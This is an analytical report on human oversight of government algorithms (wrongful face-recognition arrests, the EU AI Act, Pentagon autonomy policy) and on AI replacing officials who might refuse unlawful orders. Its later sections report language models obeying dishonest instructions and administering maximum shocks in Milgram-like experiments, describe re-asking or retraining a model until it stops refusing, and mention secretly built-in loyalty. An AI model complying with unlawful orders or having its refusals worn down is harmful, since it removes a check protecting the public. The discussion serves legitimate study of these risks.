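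In November 2026 a Colorado judge wrote that a government cannot avoid its constitutional obligations by contracting them to a third party, and let a lawsuit over Boulder's number-plate cameras go ahead, according to Denver7's *Boulder County judge lets lawsuit over Boulder’s Flock cameras move forward*. This too was an early ruling, and it concerned the city's duties, not the camera company's liability.

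Detroit has gone furthest in changing its rules after a lawsuit. Its police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches, after software matched shop footage to his driving licence photograph. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2024), filed on his behalf, quotes the then police chief calling the detective's work "clearly sloppy, sloppy". The chief was probably right, but the settlement treated the arrest as a problem with the department. In June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and to stop arresting people on a face match alone, or on a match followed by a photo line-up. Police now need independent evidence against someone before they put a matched face in a line-up. The department also agreed to train its officers and to audit every case since 2017 where it used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. A court can enforce the agreement for four years.

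The line-up rule is the most useful part, because a line-up can repeat the software's mistake. The witness in Williams's case was a security contractor who had only watched the footage.

Detroit's face recognition searches have fallen by 91% since 2023, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes*. If the figure is right, the settlement can't be the only cause, because the comparison starts the year before it, when Porcha Woodruff's arrest had already embarrassed the department. Fewer searches should produce fewer false matches. But detectives may also have stopped running searches that would have solved crimes, and the summary has no figures on that.

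## Whether required human oversight works

Detroit changed its rules only after its officers had arrested innocent people. Other governments have tried to prevent such mistakes by requiring a person to oversee the machine. Their rules specify what the overseer must be able to do, but include little about how to check whether she does it.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for policing and border control. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the companies that supply these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The companies must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI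 Act*, believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as searching a police database for a suspect's face. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. However, EU or national law can exempt police and immigration authorities on the grounds that the requirement is disproportionate, and these are the bodies most likely to detain someone because of a match. The rule may also be easy to satisfy. An explanatory recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows one of the two people to be whoever ran the search, and suggests that automatic log entries could be a sufficient record. Those entries would look much the same whether or not the two people had studied the photographs before confirming the match.

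These rules do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Public authorities, however, have until 2 August 2030 to comply, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. A police force that bought face recognition software in 2026 might therefore use it for almost four years before Article 14 applied.

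European data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. A separate 2016 directive covers police work on crime. Its Article 11 bans solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises such decisions and guarantees at least a right to human intervention.

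Both rules depend on the word "solely", so an agency could try to avoid them by hiring someone to approve everything. Regulators' guidance on the GDPR, which Green (2021) discusses in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, therefore requires oversight to be more than a "token gesture". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that a credit score could itself be an automated decision if it played a decisive part in a bank's choice whether to lend, even though a bank employee formally made that choice. Laux and Ruschemeier infer that a decision can count as automated even if everyone has complied with Article 14. It is unclear whether the court would also treat an arrest by the constable who believed the flag as automated.

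### "Appropriate" judgement over weapons

American policy on autonomous weapons is looser. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, whose current version dates from January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because no single level of judgement suits every situation. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a battery crew facing a missile has far less time to decide than an analyst with a week to study a house, but it also makes the requirement hard to violate. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticises the Pentagon for keeping the phrase from the 2012 version without clarifying it.

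The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, which seems to include software that only nominates targets for a person to approve. The analyst who approves those targets may nevertheless have less time to think than someone operating an autonomous weapon. An update to the directive was pending when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would put the words "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute. The bill would make it harder for a future defence secretary to drop the requirement, but would not clarify what it means.

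### Green's argument against relying on overseers

Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, and argues that they may do more harm than good. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. These policies let governments use algorithms that make serious mistakes, on condition that a person oversees them.
2. The condition protects the public only if the overseer can spot the mistakes and correct them.
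3. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't do this.
4. So the condition gives the public little protection.
5. It does, however, make people more comfortable with the algorithm, and it lets agencies and software companies avoid responsibility for the harm.
6. So governments should stop treating an overseer as a reason to permit a flawed algorithm.

Premise 3 is too strong if it means that people can never oversee effectively. The American hotline staff were less likely to follow risk scores when the scores were faulty, and the West Point cadets resisted most of the wrong advice they could check. Overseers do better when they have their own evidence and time to use it. Green can accept this, because he doesn't want to abolish oversight. He would require an agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works.

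Another reply is that a poor check is better than none. Suppose an algorithm makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions and its overseers catch 10. If the agency was going to use the algorithm anyway, those 10 people are better off. But if officials had made the decisions themselves with 30 errors, and the agency switched only because it could point to the overseers, there are now 40 errors instead of 30. So how strong premise 5 is depends on whether agencies would have bought the software without the promise of oversight, which is hard to establish for any one agency.

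A defender of required oversight could also say that overseers do more than catch errors. A person facing arrest can explain himself to an officer, and he may be owed that chance even if it seldom changes the result. I think that is a good reason to keep officers involved in arrests, but it doesn't justify telling the public that their oversight makes the software safe.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and show that any human oversight has empirical support, and the public would then have to review and approve the plan democratically. This makes the people who can change the workload and the software responsible. But institutions miss things too, as Australia's Ombudsman did with Robodebt. A review before adoption also would not have stopped ICE from later deleting the release option, unless such a change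 required fresh approval.

### Why a duty of awareness is hard to enforce

The AI Act partly anticipates Green's argument by naming automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 awkwardly makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of it. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the police force controls the officer's workload, her training and what happens to her if she makes a mistake. Another article requires the force to choose competent overseers and support them, but doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read a duty of awareness into that article.

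Laux and Ruschemeier argue that, because the Act requires people to be able to oversee a system "effectively", a regulator should ask whether a provider's warning worked, even if the provider decides that a warning in the manual is enough. That would be difficult, because awareness is a state of mind and one bad decision rarely proves bias. Suppose a careful officer accepts 20% of wrong flags and a biased one accepts 65%, the rate among Skitka's students. The biased officer is only about three times as likely to accept any one wrong flag, but more than 360 times as likely to accept five out of five. To use this test, a regulator would first have to know which flags were wrong.

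Some decisions may have no agreed right answer to compare them with. In Laux and Ruschemeier's example, a provider of hiring software counts a group as fairly treated if its selection rate is at least 80% of the most successful group's. If three of ten women and four of ten men get interviews, the women's rate is 75% of the men's and fails the test. An overseer who knows the candidates, or a court applying discrimination law, might still consider the result fair.

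Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is the most practical form of proof. A psychologist could examine what the overseers had been told and how long they spent on each case. Timestamps would reveal an analyst who approved targets every 20 seconds, but they would be little help with a constable who looked closely at a tattoo and explained it away. Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that providers could protect themselves by making overseers too suspicious of correct outputs. They would like the Act's accompanying technical standards to refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases.

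### Judging first, pausing and reading explanations

Agudo's experiment supports a simple remedy, which is to have an officer record her own judgement before she sees the machine's. The EDPS adds that comparing the two can help reveal automation bias. This remedy is mainly for the constable who believed the flag, but it also makes the one who had stopped checking open the image.

Having officers record their own answer before they see the system's does not work by itself. Participants in Holbrook's drone experiment also answered first and still often deferred to the robot. A police force could require a reason whenever an officer changes her answer, so that she has to weigh the evidence again. The record would also show when an officer wrote "different man" and then arrested the man on his sergeant's orders. In English law, that entry could be evidence that the officer never suspected him.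 That risk might lead the officer to refuse the order, or to write "possible match" next time.

In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways to interrupt people as they made decisions with an AI's help. Their 199 participants chose ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. The designs also helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than people who don't.

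A forced pause is a remedy for inattention, and possibly for belief. It should work best when the officer has something to examine, such as a photograph. An analyst who has only an address and a percentage will spend the extra 30 seconds looking at them again. People also get used to interruptions. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and others found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were unhelpful, so overriding them was often sensible, but an officer who dismisses 50 useless prompts a day may also dismiss the useful one.

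Explanations of machine advice are less effective than their popularity suggests. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants using machine recommendations. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited explanation that was easy to understand. Explanations had no significant effect on the Dutch police officers' trust in advice about where to look for suspects.

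An explanation can help if it makes an AI's answer easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and others found in 2023 that explanations reduced overreliance on an AI that solved mazes when the maze was hard and the explanation simple. People can follow a line drawn through a maze and see whether it hits a wall. An officer can't check a face match the same way, because a list of the features two faces share doesn't show how many strangers share them too. She would learn more from the original photograph, its date and any features that don't match. These could correct a mistaken belief in the flag, and would give an officer who is afraid to reject it something to write on the form.

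### Accountability and training

In a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people made fewer automation errors when they knew they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other things, such as speed, apparently didn't help. Romeo and Conti's review found that merely emphasising people's responsibility did not protect them, so it may matter that someone will ask about the decisions.

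Accountability is probably a good remedy for the officer who stopped checking, because it gives her a reason to look that her own experience doesn't. It could also make a credulous officer look for contrary evidence. But a force can easily hold officers accountable for the wrong thing. The station that demanded a written reason for every rejected flag made its officers accountable for disagreeing with the machine. To make them accountable for accuracy, it would have to review samples of both arrests and refusals, and judge each decision on what the officer knew at the time. If the reviewer is the sergeant who wanted the arrest, the obedient constable will have another reason to obey.

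Training works better if people see the machine fail. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner and others, 24 people ran a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, although many still did not check everything. In Skitka's experiment with individuals and pairs, training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A police course might therefore make officers more careful about arresting a man the software flagged without helping them notice a wanted man it missed.

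Both experiments tested people soon after the training. Officers might go for months without seeing a wrong flag, and the training's effect could fade long before they see one.

### Why this training fails a frightened officer

The fourth constable already suspects that the flag is wrong, so a course on automation bias can only make her surer of it. Suppose she puts the cost of arresting an innocent man at 10, and the damage to her career from refusing at 15, whether or not the man is innocent. These numbers are invented, but they show what training can and can't change:

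| Her estimate that the flag is wrong | Expected cost of arresting him | Cost of refusing | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, before training | 6 | 15 | Arrests him |
| 90%, after training | 9 | 15 | Arrests him |
| 100% | 10 | 15 | Arrests him |
| 60%, untrained but protected | 6 | 5 | Refuses |

Even if the course made her certain, she would still arrest him. The force could change her decision only by making refusal less damaging to her or by making her care more about the man.

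Fear and belief may often overlap, since an officer who fears her sergeant may persuade herself that the software is right. Training could take that excuse away, but she would still answer to the same sergeant. She may still make the arrest, feel worse about it, and be easier to blame afterwards because she knew better.

The obedient constable gets just as little from the course, because it teaches him that software makes mistakes and he thinks the decision belongs to his sergeant. Training in how to intervene might help him. Since 2016 the New Orleans police have taught officers to step in when a colleague is about to do wrong, and a force could add exercises in which a sergeant gives a mistaken order and the constable has to refuse. Milgram's participants had never practised refusing, and many seemed not to know how to stop.

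### Second reviewers and independent evidence

A second reviewer should not know the first one's answer. The EDPS distinguishes sequential checks, where the second person confirms or challenges a decision, from parallel checks, where neither person knows what the other decided. Howard's experiment suggests that a sequential check may largely repeat the first error. Ideally, the reviewer should not know the software's recommendation either. Article 14 requires "separate" verification, which allows such blind review but doesn't clearly require it.

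In the earlier example of 1,000 face searches, a single reviewer accepted 513 culprits and 129 innocent people. A second reviewer with the same error rates who judged independently would make a large difference. So would a rule that nobody may make an arrest without other evidence. For the table, assume that investigators find such evidence, for instance from phone or bank records, against 80% of the culprits and 5% of the innocent people:

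| Check | Culprits left | Innocent people left | Share who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 513 | 129 | 20% |
| Two independent reviewers | 462 | 39 | 8% |
| One reviewer and independent evidence | 410 | 6 | 1.5% |

The figure for two reviewers is optimistic. Both compare the same lookalike with the same blurred image, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. If the second always agreed with the first, all 129 innocent people would remain. Each may also try less hard because the other is there. Letting them decide together could be even worse. In a laboratory game by the economist Jan Schikora, people who had to approve a decision jointly made more corrupt choices than people who decided alone.

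A second reviewer mainly helps when the first believes the system's flag or has stopped checking. She can also help when the first is obeying an order, if she has authority and did not give the order herself. In Milgram's experiments, most participants stopped giving shocks when two experimenters gave them opposite orders. An officer who is afraid to refuse may find it easier if someone else has recorded the same doubt, but not if both report to the same sergeant.

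Corroboration rules protect the suspect even if the officer is convinced that the software is right, because she still has to find other evidence, such as bank records. Under the AI Act, from December 2027 at the earliest, police may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the output of a facial recognition search of recorded footage. Detroit's rule is more precise because it also doesn't accept a line-up as corroboration if it merely repeats the resemblance the software found.

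Such a rule also helps someone under orders. "Bring him in" sounds like an ordinary request, but if everyone at the station knows that a match alone is never enough for an arrest, a constable can see that the order is improper without knowing whether the man is guilty. A fearful officer can cite the rule instead of her own judgement. The drawback, shown in the table, is that the police can't arrest 103 culprits until they find more evidence, and some of those culprits will commit further crimes in the meantime.

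No controlled trial has tested a corroboration rule in policing. The wrongful arrests in Fargo and Kentucky suggest that such a rule would prevent some wrongful arrests, since neither suspect was in the state at the time of the crime. But Florida's rule that a match is only a lead did not prevent the arrests in and around Jacksonville, so someone outside the investigation, such as the judge who signs the warrant, has to ask what other evidence there is.

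### Planting wrong flags

Threat image projection, the airport practice of inserting fictional weapons into X-ray images, is aimed almost entirely at complacency. It might be expected to work because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and others, people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in 100 did.

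Suppose five of every 1,000 flags from a force's software are wrong, and the force adds 45 fake ones. About one in 20 of the flags an officer checks is then wrong, and she gets immediate feedback on each fake. At five minutes per check, the fakes take her less than four hours. They also give the force a set of flags it knows to be wrong, which it would otherwise lack. If she catches 36 of the 45, she probably catches around 80% of real errors of the same kind. A regulator enforcing the AI Act's duty of awareness could use such figures instead of guessing at an officer's state of mind.

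The fakes have to resemble real errors, or officers will learn to recognise the fakes and still miss the real errors. A lookalike whom the software found in a real search would be a better test than a random stranger, though the force would have to make sure nobody went to his house. The practice comes from baggage screening, and evidence from there may not apply to policing. A good score shows only that an officer notices errors when nobody is pressing her to ignore them, so the obedient and fearful constables would both score well.

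### Protecting an officer who refuses

The most direct evidence that protecting people who refuse would help comes from studies of people who had less to fear. The judges in Albright's study were more lenient when some of the blame could fall on a recommendation, and Milgram's participants were far more willing to stop when the experimenter gave instructions by telephone. Neither study tested a formal protection for police officers or soldiers, so we don't know how much one would help.

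To protect the fourth constable, the force would need to require as much paperwork for accepting a flag as for rejecting it, let her send her doubts to someone other than the sergeant, and ensure that nobody marks her down if she releases a man for good reasons and he turns out to be guilty. A written promise not to punish her would do little to reassure her if everyone remembered what happened to her colleague. The force would reassure her more by pointing to an officer who let a guilty man go and was later promoted.

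Protecting officers from punishment for refusing also protects those who refuse out of laziness or prejudice. It would cover any override by the officer who checked only the flags from the south side. A force can limit this problem by protecting only refusals made in good faith and reviewing a random sample of refusals and arrests together. It should look for patterns across many cases before it disciplines anyone, because a single bad result is little evidence that an officer was wrong to refuse or to arrest.

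## Replacing people who might refuse

A police force can protect officers who refuse only as long as it employs officers. Some writers worry about what will happen when software does most of their work. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A ruler who wants to use force unlawfully needs many soldiers, police officers and officials to cooperate.
2. Some of them may refuse, which sometimes stops the ruler or deters him from trying.
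3. AI systems could do much of their work without refusing.
4. So giving enforcement work to AI removes a check on unlawful rule.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They worry that a head of government could have a workforce of AI systems loyal only to him, and that someone could secretly build loyalty to himself into systems that appear to serve the state.

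Some people who build AI accept the argument too. *Claude's Constitution*, which the AI company Anthropic published in January 2026, sets out how its Claude models should behave. It describes the need for cooperation as "a natural check" on power. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have needed, and to refuse to help with one even if the request comes from Anthropic, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

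### Moscow and Beijing

In August 1991, senior Soviet officials who opposed Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms confined him to his holiday home, declared a state of emergency and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, then a Soviet republic, defied them from its parliament building, and thousands of people gathered outside to protect him. The plotters planned to storm the building on the night of 20 August. Officers of Alpha, the KGB's commando unit, thought the assault would kill many people and refused to take part. Some army commanders also held back. Three protesters died in a clash with armoured vehicles, but the assault never happened, and the coup collapsed the next day.

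Accounts differ on whether the plotters ever gave a final order to attack. Commanders who said they had refused had an obvious reason to say so once Yeltsin had won, and some may only have been waiting to see who would win. Either way, the plotters couldn't rely on their own troops.

The Chinese government had more success in 1989. On 20 May it imposed martial law on parts of Beijing, where students had been protesting for weeks. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into the city. His superiors replaced him, and a military court later sentenced him to five years in prison. Residents blocked the first convoys, and the soldiers withdrew. On the night of 3 June the army returned, including the 38th under another commander, and shot its way to Tiananmen Square, killing hundreds of people and perhaps thousands.

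The second premise is therefore only sometimes true. Xu took a greater personal risk than most of the officers in Moscow, but China's leaders had other generals and two weeks to bring in more troops. The Soviet plotters had few units that could storm a defended building and little time to find others. Refusal works best when the ruler cannot replace the person who refuses, and AI could provide a replacement.

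(Refusal can also obstruct a lawful government. In March 1914, dozens of British cavalry officers in Ireland said they would accept dismissal rather than act against opponents of Irish self-government, which Parliament was about to enact.)

### Twenty units

Suppose a ruler needs 20 units to carry out an unlawful order, and each has a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all of them comply is about 36% (0.95²⁰). If the ruler replaces them with 20 copies of one AI model that also has a 5% chance of refusing, and the copies all respond to the order in the same way, the chance that all 20 comply rises to 95%.

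But soldiers don't decide independently, because they hear the same rumours and watch what other units do. Suppose one order in ten is so shocking that each unit has a 41% chance of refusing it, while the chance for each of the other nine is 1%. Each unit still refuses 5% of the time on average, but the chance that all of them comply rises to 74%.

| | All 20 comply | At least one refuses | At least six refuse |
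|---|---|---|---|
| Units that decide independently | 36% | 64% | 0.03% |
| Units that react to the same shocking orders | 74% | 26% | 9% |
| Copies of one model | 95% | 5% | 5% |

The last column is less favourable to the argument. If the ruler can spare five units, as China's leaders could spare Xu, he fails only when six or more refuse. Soldiers who decide independently would almost never stop him, while copies of one model would stop him far more often because they all refuse when one does. People are a strong check if one refusal is enough to stop the ruler, or if people tend to refuse together.

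The table also assumes that the model is as likely to refuse as a soldier is, but a ruler could probably make it less likely to. He can give the model the order a thousand times in private, and reword the order or retrain the model until it complies. He can't ask 20 colonels in advance whether they would fire on a crowd, because one of them might report him. Some would-be rulers never try to seize power because they don't know who would follow them, and testing a model this way would remove much of that uncertainty.

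He also doesn't have to replace everyone. If software does the work of 16 units, the other four all comply 81% of the time, and more often if he keeps the four most loyal. A state could restore some independence by buying its software from several developers. If five different models each ran four units, and the models refused independently, all 20 units would comply 77% of the time, instead of 95% with a single model. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so their refusals may not be very independent.

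### Whether machines refuse less often

The best direct comparison comes from experiments that Nils Köbis and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, described in *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI* (Petrova, 2025). Participants wrote instructions for an agent who would report a die roll, and higher numbers earned more money. The researchers gave the same instructions to human agents and to several language models. When the instructions called for full cheating, the models almost always cheated, while about half of the human agents reported honestly despite a financial incentive to follow the instructions.

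In another version, agents reported income for a tax that went to charity. The models obeyed dishonest instructions less often than in the die game, but still far more often than people did.

This evidence supports the third premise, but it probably exaggerates how much a ruler would gain. The human agents could refuse without facing a sergeant or a court martial, so half is a generous estimate of how many officers would refuse an unlawful order. Misreporting a die roll is also a small wrong, and developers may have trained their models to be stricter about violence than about petty cheating. The models in these experiments are also more than a year old.

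The researchers also tried adding warnings, and the most effective was a specific ban on cheating, placed at the end of the participant's own message. That might help an honest agency keep its staff from misusing a model, but it wouldn't stop a ruler who writes the message himself.

Delegating to a machine also changed what people asked for. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported their own die rolls, but only 12% to 16% were when they set a machine's goal on a dial from accuracy to profit. A police chief who can ask software for more arrests may never have to give an explicit order that would embarrass him. But participants who wrote their instructions in words asked for no more cheating from machines than from people in the die game, so the vagueness of the dial seems to have mattered more than the use of a machine.

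### Language models in Milgram's experiment

Two studies reported in 2026 gave language models the role of the teacher in Milgram's experiment, in which most human participants had obeyed to the end. Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026), in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, tested 11 models on eight versions of the experiment, 30 times each. Most models reached the final shock level or came close before refusing, and they kept giving shocks even after expressing distress.

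Some refusals were lost because the program that ran the experiment accepted answers only in a set format, which models sometimes ignored when they refused. The program discarded those answers and asked again, and the model might then comply. The same thing could happen by accident in a government office. Suppose a model refuses an order 95% of the time, and each attempt is independent. If the program keeps asking, there is a 51% chance that the model complies within 14 attempts. A sergeant who had to ask a constable 14 times would know that the constable was refusing, but a program might record the 13 refusals as formatting errors.

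Ziv Ben-Zion, a brain researcher at the University of Haifa, describes a similar study in Calcalist's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*. His team ran the experiment 80 times with models that included two versions of ChatGPT, and 79% of the runs reached 450 volts. If a model refused on the grounds that it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine that it was human. The 79% is hard to compare with Milgram's figures because the researchers overrode this kind of refusal. The models later rated higher shocks as less moral than lower ones, and Ben-Zion concludes that they knew they were doing wrong. But a model could give the same ratings while treating the experiment as fiction.

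The models' training data probably includes accounts of Milgram's experiment. As a precaution, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) added a new obedience scenario. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which tests models on classic psychology experiments, reports an effect that appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. The models may have recognised the experiment and reproduced its famous result, or the name may have hinted at what to do.

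Experiments with simulated shocks can therefore show that a model will keep taking harmful steps under pressure, and that a badly designed program can turn a refusal into compliance. They can't show how often a model would help with a real unlawful arrest. A model may comply because it is copying Milgram's participants, or because it has inferred that nobody is being hurt. Neither explanation is very reassuring, since a ruler could tell a model that real arrests were a training exercise, and the model might have no way to check.

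### Obedient people and written records

Milgram's experiments and the killings in Beijing suggest that people mostly obey, but replacing them can still remove an important check on orders. If a single refusal can stop an order, even a 5% chance of refusal in each unit makes a large difference across 20 units. People who obey can also hinder a ruler by working slowly, warning the victims or talking to journalists. An office without staff would also have nobody to write a memo like Sandra Palmen's on childcare benefits, which her managers ignored but which still reached the Dutch parliament three years later.

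Another objection is that software leaves records. An agency can log every instruction it gives an AI system, while a general can deny what he said on the telephone. This helps against ordinary abuses if someone outside the agency can read the logs. ICE's changes to its detention tool left records, but researchers had to use freedom of information requests to find them. Logs are much less useful against a ruler who has already taken power, because he controls the logs and the prosecutors.

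### AI that refuses illegal orders

The most promising reply is that developers could build AI to refuse. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that the law require this of AI agents, especially those that work for governments. A law-following agent would be loyal to the person it works for, but would refuse illegal orders and not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it might get its boss into trouble.

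Their main reason is that the law controls officials largely by threatening them. An official who breaks the law can be prosecuted or sued, and software can't. In their example, an American prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a disrespectful prisoner his medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner could not sue it, because the federal civil rights law applies only to a "person". The staff who withheld the medicine would have a defence because the AI had deceived them, and in some states the government itself is immune, so the prisoner would get nothing.

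O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways to enforce the requirement. Courts could cancel directives that came from AI henchmen, and Congress could require the government to run its agents only on chips that reject uncertified agents. They are sceptical of keeping AI agents out of government altogether, because the public would lose faster and better services.

The proposal is strongest when the illegality is obvious. A model doesn't need a theory of law to refuse to forge a doctor's note. It also has no career to lose, so a well-trained model might refuse in cases where the fearful constable would not. The situation in the table's last row would then benefit the public, because a model that reliably refused would do so in all 20 units at once.

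### Who decides what is lawful

In less obvious cases, someone has to tell the model what the law is, or let it work that out. O'Keefe and colleagues set out the options without claiming to have solved the problem:

- The model could rely on its own reading of the law. But it might reach a very unusual conclusion and act on it everywhere at once.
- It could predict what a court would decide. But many rules that bind the executive never come before a court, and the model would also have to ignore the possibility of bribing the judge or getting a pardon.
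- It could accept the president's interpretation, which is normally binding within the executive branch. But the president may be the person the check is meant to restrain.

Courts are probably the best of these authorities, but relying on them creates another concentration of power. If one trial judge could change how every government agent read a statute, a single mistake would spread across the whole state. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that randomly chosen panels of judges from around the country should hear such disputes first.

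Developers also have to decide how strictly a model should apply the law. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, point out that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. They also ask whether a model should follow a law's exact wording or its purpose. A developer would make these choices in advance for every copy of the model, instead of leaving them to a human official in each case.

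The two historical cases show how much a law-following soldier would depend on its information. In Moscow, the plotters said that Gorbachev was ill and that the vice-president had taken over, which the constitution allowed if Gorbachev really couldn't do his job. A model that believed them might have obeyed. In Beijing, the constitution let the government impose martial law on parts of the city, so a model might have joined the advance that Xu refused to lead. It could still have refused to shoot unarmed people if it judged that martial law didn't allow it.

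Anthropic's approach gives a model more room to refuse in a case like Beijing. Anthropic asks Claude to consider whether power is being gained by a fair process, remains subject to courts and elections, and is being used openly. Claude's support for checks and balances doesn't have to depend on the law requiring them, since laws can change in ways that help someone concentrate power. Anthropic also forbids Claude from helping with an extreme and illegitimate seizure of power, whatever its instructions.

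That flexibility means a company has written the test of legitimacy. One question raised in Lawfare is where Anthropic's authority to write a "constitution" comes from. According to University of Oxford commentary (2026), the document never explicitly mentions human rights, although the 2023 version referred to the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that democratically enacted law is a more legitimate source of limits than moral principles outside the law. This argument is good in a working democracy but much weaker once a ruler controls the legislature and the courts.

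Either approach works only if the people who run the model leave its refusals in place. Anthropic acknowledges that training may not produce the behaviour it wants, and that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the document. A government could also train its own model, or download an open one and train it to stop refusing.
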